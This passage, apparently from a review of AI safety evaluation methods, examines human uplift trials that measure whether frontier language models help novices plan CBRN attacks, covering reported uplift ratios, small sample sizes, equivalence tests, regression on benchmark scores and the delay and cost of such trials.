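The outcome in Amazon's trial was itself a graded score. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with or without a model. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from scored its accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success from 0 to 100%. Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. The trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological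 attacks, although by one measure the model gave expert-level instructions in other domains too. A rule that flagged expert-level instructions would therefore have flagged domains where the trial did not confirm material uplift.

Some participants wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. No group revised a plan without the model, so any improvement may be partly due to the extra day.

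### Trials in developers' system cards

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of earlier trials. It uses the uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. The table shows the trials Anthropic published in 2025.

| Task | Participants | Uplift ratio | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon | Not given | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 2.1 | Yes |
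| Planning to acquire a bioweapon, later trial | Not given | Claude Opus 4 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 1.7, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.5 | Opus 4 only |
| Reconstructing a virus | Not given | Claude Opus 4.5 1.97, Claude Opus 4 1.82, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.32 | Not given |
| Acquiring an infectious virus | 24 (8 per group) | Not given | No |
| Questions about weapons risks | 30 (10 per group) | Not given | No |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times, with ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. If a ratio of 2 counted as dangerous, the model would be positive in the first trial and negative in the other two. The tasks and participants may have differed, but a reference standard that classifies the same model inconsistently is a weak basis for a threshold. Groups of eight are also so small that they give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one and a half standard deviations or more.

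The other developers' trials in the survey found no significant effect. OpenAI's trial had 25 people per group and found a ratio of 1.15, and Meta's trial on a cybersecurity challenge had 62 volunteers. The survey lists no level of uplift that a developer had declared dangerous in advance, and Gupta and colleagues write that Anthropic's and OpenAI's assessments had no predefined statistical thresholds. Even so, according to Zhang and colleagues, notable uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed to the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

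*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which compared five people who had OpenAI's o1 model with five who had only the internet. Three people in the first group and one in the second completed a harmless laboratory task at the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur 26% of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the two groups' results more alike.

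### From a trial to a label

Calling every non-significant result negative would produce many wrong labels. Suppose that five generations of models double the odds of completion and five others give no help, and that researchers test each generation in a trial like Hong's. With a 36% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, they would label about two generations positive and eight negative. About three of the eight negative labels would be wrong. A score threshold that sorted all ten generations correctly would then appear to have a false-positive rate of 40%.

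Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests instead, in which researchers claim safety only if the data rule out any uplift above a limit they set beforehand. In a simple version, a model generation is positive if the whole 95% interval lies above the limit, negative if all of it lies below, and undecided otherwise.

| Uplift that counts as dangerous | Laboratory trial (0.24 to 2.62) | Written tasks (2.63 to 6.87) |
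|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Undecided | Positive |
| 5 times | Negative | Undecided |
| 10 times | Negative | Negative |

The choice of limit is a value judgement, like deciding how bad a miss would be, and the same ratio may not mean the same danger on both kinds of task. Ratios are also unreliable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If nobody does, a single success with AI makes the ratio infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability. A trial the size of Hong's would need five successes with AI and none without it to reach statistical significance.

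Human trials would provide few labels even if every label were correct. Participants in the laboratory trial could use any model from three companies, so the trial provides a single label for that generation of models rather than one for each. If three generations tested positive and a score threshold flagged all three, the exact 95% interval for the threshold's sensitivity would run from 29% to 100%. Bounding the miss rate at 5% would require 59 independent positives, which would take almost 15 years to collect at four trials a year, even if every trial were positive.

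Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passes a threshold. Regression uses more of the information from each trial than a yes-or-no label, which would treat ratios of 0.9 and 1.9 as the same. But an equation with three coefficients can fit three ratios exactly and still predict a fourth badly.

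Some human trials should test models with low predicted uplift. If researchers ran trials only on models with high predicted uplift, they would never find a dangerous model with a low prediction, and the sensitivity of the prediction would appear to be 100%.

### Should uplift trials be routine?

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to make uplift trials a standard part of safety testing. They argue mainly that red-team exercises usually end when a model produces something harmful, without testing whether a user could act on it or could have found it with a search engine. They recommend comparing people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Testing the model alone is useful because in Zhang's trial the models often did better by themselves than with a novice. More skilful users might therefore have got better results from them.

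They also argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so a trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, such as a fivefold increase. Hong's trial met that standard despite its few completions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) guards more against false alarms, with a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. On the test that Hong's team used, this level would have raised the number of completions needed with AI from 13 to 18. A stricter level is sensible for a claim that AI helps, but it makes a dangerous model easier to miss.

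Romero-Severson and colleagues reject significance tests for such trials altogether, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail where and why people fail. They are right that a significance test provides little information for a group of five. But a description of failures can't show whether uplift is above or below a limit, so it can't be used to label a model.

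Cost is a serious objection to human trials. Hong's participants attended an average of 37 sessions, more than 22,000 hours of paid time in total, before counting staff and equipment. Written tasks are cheaper, but they don't test the manual skill that may be a beginner's main obstacle.

It is harder to show that a safe stand-in task represents the real one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating how similar the two tasks are and checking whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In their worked example, which uses numbers assumed for illustration, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the stand-in is valid, but a similarity of zero would still give a 68% chance. The uplift comparison also requires measuring uplift on the real task, which is possible for writing a plan but not for carrying it out. Hong's tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success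 at them would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job.

The participants may also differ from the people who worry policymakers. Most of Hong's were undergraduates with four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never gave a model an image to analyse. A determined attacker might try harder. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may depend on the user's expertise, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trial also measures the average effect, while the danger may come from a few exceptional users. If one novice in a hundred could use a model to its full potential, a group of 77 novices would have a 46% chance of including no such person.

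The main limitation of human trials is delay. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The comparison group also changes over time, since more people now use AI every day and search engines include it. The researchers had to block AI for this group, and four of its 76 members still reported using it occasionally.

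Positive trial results stay useful for longer than negative ones. If a trial shows that a model gives novices dangerous help, later and more capable models probably do too, and a developer can treat them as positive without a new trial. A negative result is weak evidence about the next, more capable model. Slow trials are therefore better suited to confirming that models have a dangerous capability than to clearing new models for release.
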